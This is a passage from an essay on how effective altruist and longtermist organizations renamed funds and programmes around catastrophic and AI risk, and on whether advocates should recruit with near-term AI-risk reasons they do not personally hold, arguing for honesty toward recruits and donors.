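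Zabel's team at Open Philanthropy dropped "Effective Altruism" and "Longtermism" from its name to become "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". In 2023, Longview Philanthropy's Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund. In *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) assessed the fund for the donor organization Giving What We Can as a way to reduce global catastrophic risks, and planned to give it half the budget of a new Risks and Resilience Fund. In his post on the shift, Barnes guessed that worries about public relations explained almost all of these changes.

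The label "near-termist" had problems too. Open Philanthropy stopped using it for its other main portfolio and chose "Global Health and Wellbeing", partly because the new name described the outcomes the work was meant to produce.

AI has since become more prominent in these names. By March 2025 the careers organization 80,000 Hours was shifting its focus more toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). In October 2025, Open Philanthropy's *AI Program Update* (2025) announced that the programme "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" would become "Navigating Transformative AI". Open Philanthropy wanted the name to cover the programme's full scope and correct misconceptions, though the vast majority of the grants still aimed to prevent catastrophes. One of its lesser reasons was the principle of "saying what you're for, not what you're against", which resembles the professor's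 preference for hope over alarm.

Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and one of its funds still has "Global Catastrophic Risks" in its name. The survey results suggest that these were sensible choices for a general audience. They don't show that the new names brought in more money or better recruits, and it would be hard to separate the effect of a name from the effect of news about AI's rapid progress over the same period.

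### Persuading people with someone else's reason

If the near-term reason is more popular, a longtermist may be tempted to give only that one. She can do this without saying anything false, but her listener will probably assume that it is why she chose her work, and will expect her to keep choosing projects that protect people alive now.

Suppose a student trains as an AI safety researcher because a recruiter told her that AI might kill her family. A few years later, the recruiter's organization decides that AI is likely to remain under control, and asks its staff to work on the rights of digital minds or how to divide resources in space. The recruiter sees this as a better way to reach the same goal, but the student sees it as a different goal, and she might have chosen another career or employer if she had known about it.

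Lifland's charge of dishonesty fits this case. He cared most about honesty towards people who would work directly on existential risk, since he wanted them to have coherent reasons for doing so. He was less sure how much it mattered for donors, and less sure still for policymakers. This order makes some sense, because an official can check a pandemic programme against a cost-benefit test without knowing why its advocate supports it, while a recruit relies on the advocate's judgment about projects nobody has thought of yet. But a donor who lets a fund decide where the money goes is in much the same position as the recruit.

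The objection doesn't apply to someone like Nanda, who gives the near-term reason because it is his own. He would mislead people if he talked about the distant future to please a longtermist funder. Rethink Priorities' studies could help anyone choose the most popular message, but the organization says advocates shouldn't use them to disguise their true beliefs. It hopes testing will help people explain their ideas without putting listeners off needlessly.

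A longtermist can open with the danger and still tell recruits, before they commit, that she also cares about later generations and that this may change what she works on. A commenter on Alexander's post recommended being open about both the philosophical and the factual claims. This openness might put off some recruits, but perhaps not many. In the British study, longtermism scored 4.75 out of 7 even with its description attached, slightly more favourable than neutral.
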